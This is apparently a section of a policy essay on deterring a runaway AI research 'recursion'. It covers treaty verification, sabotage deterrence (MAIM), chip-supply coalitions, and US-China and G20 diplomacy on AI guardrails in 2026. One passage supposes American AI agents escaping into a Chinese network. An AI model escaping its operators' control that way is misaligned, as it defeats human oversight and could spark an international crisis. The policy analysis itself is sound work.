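The threat to leave a treaty deters cheating if cheating brings only a small or slow advantage. The Soviet Union took six years to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal, and the United States could safely wait. Waiting would be riskier during a recursion. If one country cheated and its research ran at ten times the usual speed, and the other needed five months to notice and restart its own project, the first would by then have made more than four years' progress, and leaving the treaty would be a poor remedy.

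A treaty against superintelligence would therefore need a way to stop a violation quickly, and it is hard to think of one that doesn't resemble a maiming attack. The treaty might not need this if both governments feared a disaster as much as Katzke and Futerman think they should, because neither would then want to cheat. It would mainly have to reassure each side that the other wasn't cheating.

A treaty would still improve MAIM, even if the weapons were the same. Members would have agreed in advance what was forbidden, who would investigate and what consequences a violation could bring. If a state expelled inspectors and its datacentre was then sabotaged, it would find it harder to call the attack unprovoked and might be less likely to retaliate.

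### Two powers or many

An agreement between the United States and China would be a major achievement but not global cooperation, because it wouldn't bind Russia, a European laboratory or a company that moved abroad. Vaynman and Volpe consider a two-power arrangement insufficient because several governments and many private companies already have significant AI capabilities.

They may be too pessimistic about the next few years. The United States and China lead by a wide margin, and a third country would need a huge supply of advanced chips to catch up. Washington, Beijing and a few chipmaking countries could make those chips very difficult to get. Nuclear diplomacy is a partial model. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite their rivalry, and a group of nuclear suppliers restricted sales to countries outside the treaty, such as India.

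Such an arrangement would weaken with time. If better algorithms cut computing needs by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. More countries could then attempt it, so a deal between two powers might be enough at first but would have to gain members over time.

Many states could also share the work of deterrence. Yudkowsky's proposed alliance would have enforced a worldwide ban by airstrike if necessary, but a coalition might start by cutting off supplies. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory they use. Together these countries could threaten to stop supplying any project that began a recursion, including an American one.

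This would be less violent than a maiming attack, and one nervous government couldn't trigger it alone. But chips already delivered would keep running, so the threat would have to come early. Taiwan and South Korea might also not dare to carry out the threat, because they depend on the United States for their defence.

### What diplomacy has produced

The United States and China have made more progress on talks than on measures they could verify. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described a September meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. According to the White House fact sheet on the September Trump-Xi summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is meant for exchanging views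 on risks and benefits. Along with a channel for AI incidents, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News reported.

Bessent added in a November speech that either country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident, and that he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

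Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, with their disputes over chips unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He didn't say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

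The understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions is almost as vague. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It also isn't entirely new, since Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

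These talks have therefore addressed only one of the five conditions for a stable standoff, the control of crises. If American AI agents escaped into a Chinese network, a working channel could let Washington warn Beijing before anyone mistook the accident for an attack. But the two governments have not announced a shared red line, inspections or limits on hardening. Trump rejected openness in September, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That is a natural view for the country in the lead, but it means China must rely on spying to follow American progress.

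Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that human control of AI would be central to the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China and Russia. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

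So far the compact is only a proposal. G20 leaders won't meet in Manchester until 27 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), and their joint declarations aren't legally binding. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He will probably find independent checks the hardest part to accept. Incident reporting should be easier, because he and Xi have already agreed to report incidents to each other.
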